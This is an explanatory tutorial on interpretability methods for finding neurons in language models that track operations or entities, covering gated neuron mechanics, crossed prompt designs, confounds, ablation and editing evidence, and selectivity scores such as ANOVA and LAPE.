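# Finding and testing neurons in language models that track operations or entities

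## What does it mean for a neuron to track an operation or an entity?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". In this prompt, "The capital of" names an operation, and "France" names the entity to apply it to. Changing only the entity to "Japan" makes the answer "Tokyo", while changing only the operation to "The currency of" makes it "the euro".

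The model's answer depends on both the operation and the entity, so something inside the model has to vary with each. One line of work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, looks for this variation in neurons. Neurons are small computing elements, and a model may have hundreds of thousands of them. A neuron tracks an operation if its activity follows the operation across many entities, and it tracks an entity if its activity follows the entity across many operations.

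Some evidence suggests that models represent the two separately, at least in certain tasks. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) gave models short family histories, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and recorded the internal activity at each word. It then replaced the activity at the first "Beth" with the activity at "Eve" from a different family, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The models answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. The swap carried over Eve's name but not her old family, so the models seem to represent a name separately from its place in the family. Because the experiment swapped whole patterns of activity and did not isolate neurons, it leaves open whether different neurons represent the name and the place or the same neurons represent both.

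### Inside one neuron

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that all the components share. In each layer an attention module first adds information from other tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, or feed-forward block) adds the result of a computation on that token alone:

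h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the attention modules and MLP blocks have added up to that point. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed.

The neurons sit in the MLP block. Many recent models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated version of it. Let x be the residual stream at one token, after a rescaling step that keeps its size under control. Neuron i then has the activation

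a_i = σ(w_gate,i · x) (w_up,i · x)

and the whole block adds this sum to the residual stream:

Σ a_i v_i

Training fixes the three vectors w_gate,i, w_up,i and v_i, and only x changes from token to token. The dot product w · x measures how far x points in the direction of w. It is large and positive when the two line up, negative when they oppose each other and near zero when they are nearly perpendicular. The two input vectors, w_gate,i and w_up,i, therefore detect directions in the residual stream. The function σ (called Swish or SiLU in Llama models) returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, and roughly zero when the input is strongly negative. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron does much, while the other factor, w_up,i · x, sets how much and with which sign. The neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of its output vector v_i to the residual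 stream.

For example, if the gate product is 3 and the up product is 2, σ gives about 2.9 and the activation is about 5.7, so the neuron adds about 5.7 times v_i. If the up product is −2, the neuron subtracts the same amount. If the gate product is −3, σ gives about −0.14, and the neuron contributes almost nothing whether the up product is 2 or −2.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the example of a neuron whose gate direction stands for "a verb comes next" and whose up and output directions both stand for the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron pushes the residual stream further towards "review" if it already points that way, and further away if it points away. Large activations of either sign therefore affect the output, so a count of active neurons needs to include both. Feldhus and Kopf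 (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, treat a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. That suits the older block without a gate, but in a gated model it would miss every neuron that acts through a negative activation.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, searched Llama-3-8B for neurons that help to predict nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Every neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a ten-token prompt produces about 4.6 million values. A statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate, run once on each neuron, would pass about 23,000 neurons by chance, even if none had any connection with the property under study. Studies also differ in which value they score. Saki Norouzi and colleagues used w_up,i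 · x, before the gate multiplies it, so their scores do not carry over directly to studies of the full activation a_i.

Some researchers select coordinates of the residual stream. These are not neurons in the sense used here, because every attention module and MLP block can write to the same coordinate. "Unit" is the neutral word for any single coordinate that researchers select, whether in an MLP block or the residual stream.

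Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human. Barez and colleagues use the term only when two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour on both. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons, and any one neuron is part of many combinations. A neuron that looks like a "capital of" neuron on a list of geography questions may therefore respond just as strongly to something unrelated that is not on the list. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the neuron the wrong thing to study. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found that different functions use separate mixtures of neurons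 in networks where single neurons show no such specialisation.

### Operations and entities

An operation is what the prompt asks the model to do, and an entity is what the operation applies to. Research on these neurons uses three main kinds of task, and "operation" and "entity" have slightly different meanings in each.

Researchers who study factual recall write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The relation is the operation, the subject is the entity and the object is the answer. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses such triples and applies each relation, such as a person's mother or father, to many people.

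In arithmetic, the operation is the operator and the entities are its operands, so in 7 + 9 the operation is addition and the entities are 7 and 9. Addition is distinct from the plus sign, since a word problem can call for addition without containing one. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests Llama-3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. A neuron that tracks addition should respond in all three formats, while a neuron that responds only to the character "+" tracks the symbol.

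In the remaining kind of task, the operation changes an entity's state, whereas "capital of" only looks up a fact about the entity. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that describe the contents of seven boxes and then give instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". If Box 2 held a clock and a jar, the correct completion of "Box 2 contains the" is now "clock". A prompt can contain several operations (put, remove or move), and each involves at least two entities, the object and the box.

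In this last task, the model can also combine the operation and the entity in one representation. Tang and colleagues found that the models handle "remove" with a kind of tag that suppresses the removed object everywhere, which let them predict where the models would make mistakes. A neuron that responded to such a tag would be hard to classify, because it would detect roughly "jar, removed".

Operation and entity are roles, and the same thing can fill different roles in different prompts. The number 16 is the answer to 7 + 9 and an entity in 16 ÷ 4. Paris can be the answer to a question about France or the subject of another question. A neuron that is highly active at the end of "7 + 9 =" may therefore be responding to addition, to the 7, or to the 16 that the model is about to produce. Among the neurons that matter for arithmetic, Naganna and colleagues distinguish some that respond to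 patterns in the operands, such as both numbers being the same, from others that respond to patterns in the result, such as its remainder after division by some number.

### Correlation, necessity and control

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that is very active on "capital of" prompts and barely active on everything else in the test set. Calling it the "capital neuron" can mean several quite different claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

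The most modest claim is that the neuron's activation correlates with the operation, rising when the prompt contains it. Observation alone can establish this claim but nothing stronger. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals as an example. If the activity in some layer predicts whether a model will refuse a harmful request, then refusal can be read off that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes the refusal, because an earlier part of the model could be driving both the activity and the refusal. Similarly, the supposed capital neuron could be responding to the word "capital", to geography in general, or to the fact that a place name is about to come up, and the model might answer just as well without it.

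A neuron is necessary if the model would answer less well without it. The standard test is ablation, in which researchers replace the neuron's activation while the model runs. They set it to zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a different prompt, then measure how much worse the model answers.

Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, asked Qwen3.8-27B to name both the pattern in a short text (a tipping point, for instance) and its subject area. After the "tipping point" neurons were set to zero, the model named a different pattern but still got the subject right. Setting the subject-area neurons to zero had the opposite effect: the model could no longer name the subject but still named the pattern. This is probably the closest anyone has come to separating an operation from an entity by ablating neurons for each in one model. It is still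 not very close, because a pattern that runs through a text is not the same as an operation that a prompt asks for. Each set also contained between 40,000 and 53,000 neurons, Nordfors does not disclose how they were chosen, and the published cases were selected because the test worked.

If ablating a neuron lowers performance on a task, the model may only have become worse at everything, which is why good studies also ablate other neurons for comparison. The neuron may still have contributed to the task even if performance doesn't drop, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

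A neuron controls an operation if changing the neuron in a chosen way changes the model's performance of the operation as you predicted. Naganna and colleagues ran a similar test on a selected set of neurons. They took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this repaired more than 97% of the failures. The copied activations had a strong effect on the output, but the two runs had the same operands, so the activations may have carried the answer rather than the operation.

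Most of the practical interest in control comes from editing, which means changing a model, usually by altering its weights, so that it gives a different output from then on. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) writes a factual edit as (s, r, o) → (s, r, o*), where the subject s and relation r stay the same and the object o changes to o*.

We cannot conclude that a model stores something at a location just because an edit there works, as Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They picked the 16 attention heads (components of the attention modules) out of 1,024 whose activity best predicted whether an answer was true, and searched for the best possible edit at those heads. The edit made the model about as truthful as retraining the full model did. But edits found the same way at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked equally well. The experiment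 used heads, but the same reasoning applies to neurons. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the more general point that a successful edit does not show that the edit had to be made at that location, or that no other location would have worked better. The reverse inference, from finding a mechanism to being able to control the behaviour, also fails. Barez and colleagues warn that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests may not give reliable control.

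The distinction between tracking an operation and tracking an entity matters when changing one fact in a model. Suppose a person has changed jobs and the model still names the old employer. The edit should change only that person's employer. Altering neurons that track the relation "employer of" may also change the model's answers about everyone else's employer, while altering neurons that track the person may change its answers about that person's birthplace and spouse.

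There is weak evidence that the two kinds of damage are distinct. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) found that methods that could change the object for a given subject and relation did badly at changing the relation between a given subject and object, even though both edits concern the same triple. The paper's explanation is that models store entity knowledge and relation knowledge partly in different places, but this is a guess. The methods may have done badly simply because they were built to change objects, not relations. Either way, high activation on "Who employs this person?" doesn't show whether a neuron tracks the person or the relation. Distinguishing the two requires asking other questions about the same person and the same question about other people.

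## How can prompts be built so that operation and entity can be told apart?

Suppose a researcher records one neuron while a model reads simple prompts about three countries. The made-up numbers below show the neuron's mean activation on each kind of prompt. For example, the 5 in the top left corner is for "The capital of France is".

| | France | Japan | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | 6 | 4 |
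| language | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| currency | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the researcher had tested only the capital of France, the language of Japan and the currency of Brazil (the diagonal of the table), the values would have been 5, 2 and 2. The high value comes from the only prompt about a capital, which is also the only prompt about France. The neuron could be a "capital" neuron or a "France" neuron, or it could respond only to the two together. Repeating the same three prompts would not distinguish between these explanations.

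Across the full grid, the neuron averages 5 on capital prompts and 1 on each of the other operations, while its averages for the three countries are 2, 3 and 2. It therefore follows the operation, perhaps with a slight preference for Japan. A "France" neuron would have had high values throughout the France column. A variance calculation on the same nine numbers quantifies this pattern.

A prompt set like this one, which pairs every operation with every entity, is called a crossed design. The grid contains 18 minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one respect. Nine differ only in the country and nine only in the question. The diagonal contains no minimal pairs, because any two of its cells differ in both.

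Minimal pairs are enough when a property has only two values. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) looked for grammar neurons with BLiMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. It kept the 5% of neurons in each module that most reliably preferred the grammatical sentence. A search for both operation and entity neurons needs the grid because it must include pairs that vary each factor.

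The grid also shows whether the effects of the two factors add up. Going from language to capital raises the activation by 4 for every country, but going from currency to capital raises it by 5 for France and Japan and only 2 for Brazil. Statisticians call this dependence on the country an interaction, and a neuron that responded only to "capital of France" would have a very large one. Qin and colleagues tested for additivity in their family histories, using all four pairings of two names with two roles. If name and role are additive, changing the role should shift the model's activity in the same way whatever the name, and they report that it roughly does. They measured whole patterns of activity, though, which can be roughly additive even if some neurons in them are not.

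Crossing is just as useful when researchers intervene on a model. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into the last token of another, in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the state came from a prompt about the language of France and went into one about its capital, a switch from "Paris" to "French" could mean that either the operation or the finished answer had carried over. To distinguish the two, Agarwal also copied the state from a prompt about the language of Japan into the prompt about France's capital. "French" would now mean that the operation alone had carried over, and "Japanese" would mean that the answer had. At the layer where this worked best in each model, the operation alone carried over in 79–86% of cases and the answer in at most 11%. Agarwal selected no neurons, so the result doesn't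 show which ones carry the operation.

### Properties that come with the operation

Crossing rules out the country as an explanation for the capital neuron's response, but it does not rule out other properties that always accompany the operation. These properties are confounds. They vary together with the operation, so a neuron that responds to one of them looks the same as a neuron that responds to the operation itself.

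The answer type is one example. Capitals are always cities, so the neuron may be responding because a city name comes next. Adding more countries doesn't help, because their capitals are cities too. The solution is to add an operation with the same type of answer, such as "largest city". For France, the answer to both questions is Paris, so a neuron that responds much more to one question than the other can't be responding to the answer. For Brazil, the answers are Brasília and São Paulo, which differ but are both cities.

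Keeping the answer the same while changing what leads to it also helps. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B about every month combined with every offset from 1 to 24 months. One month after February and seven months after August are both March, but the sums behind them are 3 (1 + 2) and 15 (7 + 8). When the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from such questions into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave different numbers for the two sums. The copied state therefore contained the sum rather than the month. The experiment could not have shown this if each month had come from only one sum.

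Entity type is harder to separate from the operation. Only companies have a CEO, so a "CEO of" neuron and a "company" neuron look the same if all the other prompts are about people, landmarks and stars. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* tried to rule out entities as an explanation by using almost entirely different subjects for each relation and testing the neurons on new subjects. This does rule out some explanations, since a neuron for NVIDIA, for instance, can't explain a response to companies outside the original set.

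A neuron that responds to companies in general would still pass the test, because the new entities are also companies. Disjoint entity sets make this confound harder to detect, because no two prompts keep the entity the same and change the relation. The design again covers only the diagonal of the grid, with many entities in each cell. The paper concludes in an appendix that entities are not a confounding factor, but its analysis finds a large overlap between the neurons for "CEO of" and those for companies in general.

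To tell operation and entity apart, researchers can ask several questions about the same entities, for example about a company's CEO, headquarters and founding year. A neuron that responds to all three is more likely to track companies. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that try to isolate single concepts inside a model, applies this approach to 3,552 cities and six attributes: country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent. Pairing every city with every attribute would give 21,312 combinations. However, the attributes are not independent, because a city's country fixes its continent and usually its language.

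Wording is the easiest confound to overlook, because an operation usually comes with its own word. The neuron in the example might respond to the word "capital" in any sense. To check, researchers can express the same operation without that word, as in "The French government sits in the city of", or use the word in a different sense, as in "venture capital in France". Entities can also be reworded. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) shows the model each number as digits ("17") and as a word ("seventeen"), and compares how a neuron's activation changes with the number in the two formats.

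*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) has an unusually thorough control for wording, using Python code and the model OpenCoder-1.5B. One set of 1,440 prompts contains "for" as the start of a loop. A control set of the same size contains "for" elsewhere, such as in a comment, a string or part of a name. Subtracting a neuron's average on the control set from its average on the loop set leaves its response to the loop rather than the word.

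Python also uses "for" in comprehensions, a compact way to build a list. When Wilam took the top 5% of neurons for each use, about a quarter of the neurons in one set were also in the other. Two random sets would share 5%, and two sets for the loop from separately drawn prompts shared 87%. The shared word therefore explains at most some of the overlap, and the model processes the two uses quite differently.

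### Position, length, frequency and knowledge

Researchers have to choose the token at which to read a neuron's activation. In a left-to-right language model, the activation at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The activation at "France" can therefore reflect the operation in "The capital of France is" but not in "France's capital is", where "capital" comes later. Comparing the activations at "France" in these two prompts would confuse the neuron's response with the effect of word order.

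The simplest remedy is to measure neuron activations at the same kind of position in every prompt. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), which searches for neurons that respond to one entity, measures activations at the last token of the entity's name. A search for operation neurons would more naturally use the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

The choice of token position can change the conclusion. In early and middle layers, Agarwal found that copying the state at the entity's token changed the answer to match the new entity in 90–100% of cases, while copying the state at the last token did so in about 2.4%. In late layers the pattern reversed. A researcher who looked only at the last token in the middle layers might wrongly conclude that the model had no information about the entity yet. Averaging over all tokens, as *On Relation-Specific Neurons in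 Large Language Models* does, avoids choosing a position but gives long entity names more weight than short ones.

Longer names also make longer prompts, and length alone can affect the neurons. When Wilam lengthened the prompts, a median of only 2.4% of a construct's neurons were sensitive to the change, but 49% were for the "for" loop and 55% for the "with" statement. Part of this sensitivity comes from the scoring, which compares each activation with normal values from the same fifth of a prompt, so extra text can change the comparison. Researchers can match prompts by token count or give every cell the same mix of short and long prompts.

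Matching can fail, however, so the finished prompts are worth checking. Wilam designed the prompt generator to surround the target and control versions of "for" with the same mix of other statements, and did the same for seven similar constructs. In all eight, the share of at least one neighbouring statement still differed between the two versions by 19 to 68 percentage points, though the intended limit was 15.

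A crossed design partly controls for word frequency. A neuron that responds to common country names will respond to "France" whatever the question, so it won't be mistaken for a capital neuron, but it could be mistaken for a France neuron. Including other countries whose names are about as common, such as Germany, along with some rare ones, guards against this. The operations need similar care, because "capital of" is a more common phrase than "currency of". Frequency probably matters in practice, since *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* reports its clearest results for popular entities.

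Finally, the model may answer some prompts incorrectly. If it gets every capital right but few currencies, a neuron that is active when the model is confident will look like a capital neuron. Many researchers therefore discard the prompts that the model gets wrong, but this can unbalance the grid. If the model got the language of Brazil wrong and the researcher dropped that cell from the example, the neuron's average for Brazil would rise from 2 to 3, although the neuron had not changed.

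The same problem would arise with real data. For offsets up to one full cycle, Feucht and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most errors were on questions that require counting past the end of the cycle, such as "two months after December". Discarding the errors would therefore remove more questions about December than about January.

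A wrong answer also doesn't mean that the model failed to carry out the operation. On month questions that the model got wrong, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum in 63% of their interventions. The model had added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month. It is safer to keep an entity only if the model answers every question about it correctly, and to analyse the excluded entities separately. This leaves no holes in the grid, but it favours famous entities, which brings back the frequency problem.

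### Templates and held-out prompts

Researchers can counterbalance a property they can't hold constant by spreading it evenly over the grid of operations and entities. One such property is the template, a sentence with gaps for the operation and the entity. If every capital prompt uses "The ___ of ___ is" and every language prompt uses "In ___, the ___ is", the template always changes with the operation, so their effects can't be told apart. Using both templates in every cell of the grid separates them.

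Using three templates in every cell of the nine-cell grid takes 27 prompts. Using one template per cell reduces this to nine, and the templates can be arranged so that each appears once with every operation and once with every country. But an unusual value in one cell could then come from its template, so this arrangement is a poor way to look for interactions between operation and country.

Experiments that change a model's internal state need a different kind of balance. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes a part of RAVEL, tests whether a method has found where the model represents a single attribute of a city. Replacing the model's representation of Paris's country should change its answer to a question about the country, but not to one about the continent. Half of MIB's prompts are about the attribute that the experiment changes, and half are about another one. Without the second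 half, a method that replaced everything about Paris would get a perfect score.

There is good evidence that a single template per cell is not enough. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits, the parts of a model that matter for a task. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "is" or "are", and the circuits fell into two clearly separate groups depending on the template. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar finding for a task in which the model has to work out who received something. Both results concern circuits, but which neurons are selected could easily depend on the template too.

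Researchers should also set some prompts aside and use them only to test the selected neurons. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) divides its groups of names into 128 for training, 32 for development and 64 for the final test, with no overlap. Testing on new names can show that the result doesn't depend on particular entities, but it doesn't rule out dependence on the wording. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* tests new entities with the same one or two English templates per relation that it used to find the neurons, so a neuron that responds to the phrasing could pass the test. A stricter test would combine new entities with new templates.

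After the first few dozen prompts, the choice of what to vary matters more than the number of prompts. Wilam found that, for a typical construct, a neuron-by-neuron profile based on 56 prompts was almost identical to one based on 720. Changing the proportions of the surrounding code, however, changed the profile more than twice as much as drawing a new set of prompts in the same proportions.

### When crossing is impossible

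Some grids of operations and entities can't be complete. Countries have no CEOs and companies have no official languages, so if a grid crosses "CEO of" and "language of" with countries and companies, half its cells will have no true answer. A researcher could still ask for the CEO of France, but a neuron's response might then reflect how odd the question is.

One option is to cross operations with entities only within each entity type, asking one set of questions about every company and another set about every country. This can show that a neuron distinguishes "CEO of" from "headquarters of" for the same company, but not that it tracks "leader of" in general. Testing that requires an operation that applies to several types, such as asking who leads a company, a country or an orchestra.

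Another option is to supply the facts in the prompt, as with the family histories and boxes in the previous section. Any name can be anyone's daughter and any object can go in any box, so the researcher can fill the whole grid with true answers that the model can't have memorised. But reading a fact from the prompt may involve different neurons from recalling one learned in training, so the results may not apply to factual recall.

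If neither option works, the claim has to be narrower. If a neuron was tested only on companies, we can't tell from the data whether it tracks "CEO of", "company" or both.

### Two experiments that crossed their factors

Crossed designs are much older than language models. Barbu, Siddharth and colleagues (2014), in *The Compositional Nature of Event Representations in the Human Brain*, used one to test whether the brain represents an action separately from its object. Seven people watched short videos while functional MRI measured blood oxygen in their brains, an indirect sign of brain activity. In each video, one of four actors carried, folded or left a chair, a shirt or a tortilla. Carrying and leaving were each filmed in two directions, and folding in two locations. This gave 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, and each of the eight scanning runs showed every combination once. The researchers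 chose objects that could all be carried, folded and left, so the verb gave no clue about the object.

They then trained classifiers to identify the verb and the object from the scans. A joint classifier that learned each verb-object pair as a unit was right 49.58% of the time. Separate verb and object classifiers together got both words right 47.94% of the time. Guessing would give about 11%. The similar scores suggest that folding a shirt and folding a chair produce related patterns. If the patterns were unrelated, the verb classifier would have had little to learn and the joint classifier should have done much better.

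However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the joint classifier. It had about 56 training examples for each pair, while the verb classifier had about 168 for each verb, so the joint classifier may have missed real differences between pairs. The test runs also reused some videos from the training runs, because each combination appeared eight times but had at most seven videos. When the researchers tested the classifiers on people whose scans they had not used for training, the results were lower but still above chance. They left out the verb-location pairing because location varied only for folding.

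Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, used a 2×2 design to look for features of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B that combine two properties. The features come from additional networks that Claflin trained to break the model's activations into simpler parts, so they are not neurons. The texts were formal or informal, and emotional or neutral, in all four combinations. Of the 7,500 features, number 4022 varied most between the four conditions (F = 26.72, where F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them). This alone doesn't show that the feature combines the two properties, because a feature that tracked only emotion would also vary between the conditions.

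Claflin therefore set the feature to different values and measured how the model's scores changed for four groups of words, such as formal emotional words ("devastated") and casual neutral ones ("yeah"). The effect on formal and casual words depended on whether the words were emotional, which is an interaction (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). A control feature showed no such pattern. The evidence is fairly weak, because chance alone would produce a result this strong about once in 37 tries and Claflin tested several settings of the feature.

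## How is a neuron's selectivity scored and ranked?

The nine-cell table in the previous section showed that the example neuron follows the operation. Llama-3-8B has 458,752 neurons, too many to inspect one table at a time, so researchers reduce each neuron's activations to a single score and rank the neurons by it. Each score keeps only some features of the activations, so two scores applied to the same recordings can pick out very different neurons.

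### Comparing averages

The simplest score is the difference of means. A neuron's score for "capital of" is its mean activation on the capital prompts minus its mean on all the other prompts. The example neuron averages 5 on the three capital prompts and 1 on the other six, so its score for "capital of" is 4. Its score for France is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.

The difference of means depends on the neuron's scale. If one neuron's activations run from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 1, a slight preference in the first neuron can outscore a perfect separation in the second. Welch's t corrects for this by dividing the difference by its estimated uncertainty:

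t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

m₁ and s₁² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activations on the n₁ capital prompts, and m₀, s₀² and n₀ are the same quantities for the other prompts. The example neuron gets t = 4 / √(1/3 + 0.8/6) ≈ 5.9 for "capital of" and about −0.3 for France.

However, t measures how confident we can be that the two means differ, not how much they differ. With ten times as many prompts and the same means and variances, t would be about three times as large, but the neuron would be no more selective. On a large prompt set, a neuron with a small but consistent preference can reach the top of the list. Both scores also pool the other operations, so a neuron that responds equally to capitals and languages, but not to currencies, still gets a positive score for "capital of".

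Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed a score for the whole factor rather than for one of its values. It adds up the absolute differences between the means q(z) of every pair of labels:

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

If we count each pair once, the example neuron scores 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 for operation and 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for country. The score is quick to compute, but it doesn't show which operation the neuron prefers. It also leaves out the variance, so it has the same problem with scale as the difference of means.

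### Dividing the variance between operation and entity

A crossed design allows a fuller calculation called a two-way analysis of variance, which starts from the total variation in the table. The nine activations have a mean of 7/3, and their squared distances from that mean add up to a total variation of 38.

The next step is to find how much of this comes from the operation. The operation means of 5, 1 and 1 differ from the overall mean by 8/3, −4/3 and −4/3. Their squares add up to 32/3, and each mean covers three cells, so the operation accounts for 32. The same calculation with the country means of 2, 3 and 2 gives 2, which leaves 4 that neither the operation nor the country accounts for on its own.

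| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 32 | 84% |
| Country | 2 | 5% |
| Remainder | 4 | 11% |
| Total | 38 | 100% |

The remainder is the variation not explained by adding the effects of operation and country. For the currency of Brazil, adding the effects predicts 1 + 2 − 7/3 ≈ 0.67, but the activation was 2. This cell contributes 1.8 of the remaining 4.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) uses a one-factor version, the correlation ratio, to score how well a neuron's activation separates sentences by language or language family. The ratio compares variation between groups with variation within them. In the example, the ratio for operation would also be 32/38, or 84%, but it would treat the country's effect as variation within groups. It therefore can't distinguish a neuron that also tracks entities from one that is only noisy.

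The two-way version can also detect neurons that respond to a particular fact. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 9 on "The capital of France is" and 0 on the other eight prompts. The total sum of squares is 72. Operation and country account for 18 each, and their interaction accounts for the other 36, or half the variation, because the neuron's response to "capital" depends entirely on the country. If the neuron responded to only one prompt in a grid of ten operations and ten countries, the interaction would account for 82%.

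A neuron that responds at random would on average show the same shares on the nine-cell grid: 25% for operation, 25% for country and 50% for the remainder. With one value per cell, the remainder contains both interaction and noise, and no calculation can separate them. The researcher needs several prompts in each cell, such as one from each of three templates. The variation in activation within each cell then gives an estimate of the noise, and any variation in the remainder beyond what that noise would produce is interaction.

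In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) applied a two-way decomposition, by speaker's emotion and by language, to individual neurons in four models that take speech as input. For each combination of emotion and language, they measured P, the fraction of tokens at which the neuron's activation was positive. This let them estimate the noise as P(1 − P)/T, where T is the number of tokens, and subtract it. The correction mainly affects the interaction, because averaging over languages has already removed most of the noise from the emotion effect. It may be too small, because the formula treats neighbouring tokens in a recording as independent.

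Among the 0.5% of neurons that scored highest for emotion, only 30% to 59% of the variation in their response to emotion was common to all the languages, depending on the model. The rest changed with the language, or perhaps with the recording conditions, since each language came from a single dataset. An operation neuron could have the same weakness, because a high average for "capital of" can hide very uneven responses to different countries.

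Favouring consistent neurons could help fix this. Zhao and colleagues tested the score μ − λσ, where μ is a neuron's average score across languages, σ is the spread of those scores and λ sets the penalty for inconsistency. A small penalty worked best. Above λ ≈ 1, the selected neurons had much less effect on the model's recognition of emotions, and by λ ≈ 3 they had about the same effect as randomly chosen ones. Heavy penalties favour neurons that respond weakly in every language, because their scores vary little.

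Their results also show how much missing data matters. In two models, every combination of language and emotion had data, and ranking neurons by the emotion effect gave almost the same set as pooling all the data (a Jaccard similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical sets). In the other two, some combinations had too few correct answers to use, and the similarity fell to between 0.41 and 0.63.

### Scores based on order or frequency

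Average precision uses only the order of the activations. The researcher ranks the prompts from highest to lowest activation and, at each capital prompt, calculates the fraction of prompts so far that are about capitals. Average precision is the mean of these fractions. The example neuron has its three highest activations on the three capital prompts, so its average precision is 1. If a prompt about something else had ranked third and the last capital prompt fourth, the fractions would be 1, 1 and 3/4, with a mean of 0.92.

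*Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) calls units that score highly in this way "expert units". It examined 414,720 units in GPT2-L, and forcing only the top 50 for football made the model write about football. *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021) ranks units by the same score. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) used the score to find neurons for the Big Five personality traits, with 60 statements from a personality questionnaire as prompts.

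Average precision does not depend on the neuron's scale, so it also ignores the size of the difference in activation. A neuron with activations of 2.01 on capital prompts and 2.00 on all others would score a perfect 1. A neuron that becomes less active on capital prompts gets a very low score, even if the drop is reliable. Perfect scores also occur easily by chance on a small grid. There are 84 ways to choose three prompts out of nine, so the three capital prompts would rank highest by chance for about 5,500 of the neurons in Llama-3-8B.

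Researchers who look for neurons specific to one language, such as French, often count how frequently a neuron is active. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the most common score of this kind, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each language k, they measured the fraction p_k of tokens at which the neuron's activation was above zero. They then rescaled these fractions to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy:

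p′_k = p_k / Σ p_j

LAPE = −Σ p′_k log p′_k

The entropy is low if most of the neuron's activity comes from one language, and highest if the neuron is active equally often in all of them. The same formula works for operations. If a neuron is active on 60% of tokens in capital prompts and 10% in both language and currency prompts, the rescaled values are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is then 0.74, compared with a maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10.

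The score depends only on the proportions between languages, so a neuron active on 0.6%, 0.1% and 0.1% of tokens scores the same as one active on 60%, 10% and 10%. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and kept only those that were active more often than a set minimum in at least one language. For LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model they tested, the minimum was 51.5% of tokens. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which uses LAPE to compare programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on thresholds like these.

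A low entropy also doesn't mean that a neuron is specific to one thing. A neuron that is active on 60% of tokens for capitals, 60% for languages and none for currencies has an entropy of 0.69, so LAPE ranks it as more specific than the neuron above that clearly prefers capitals. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) makes the same point about neurons shared by several languages. In LLaMA-2 70B, about a quarter of the neurons that Tang and colleagues found for Chinese and Japanese were common to both.

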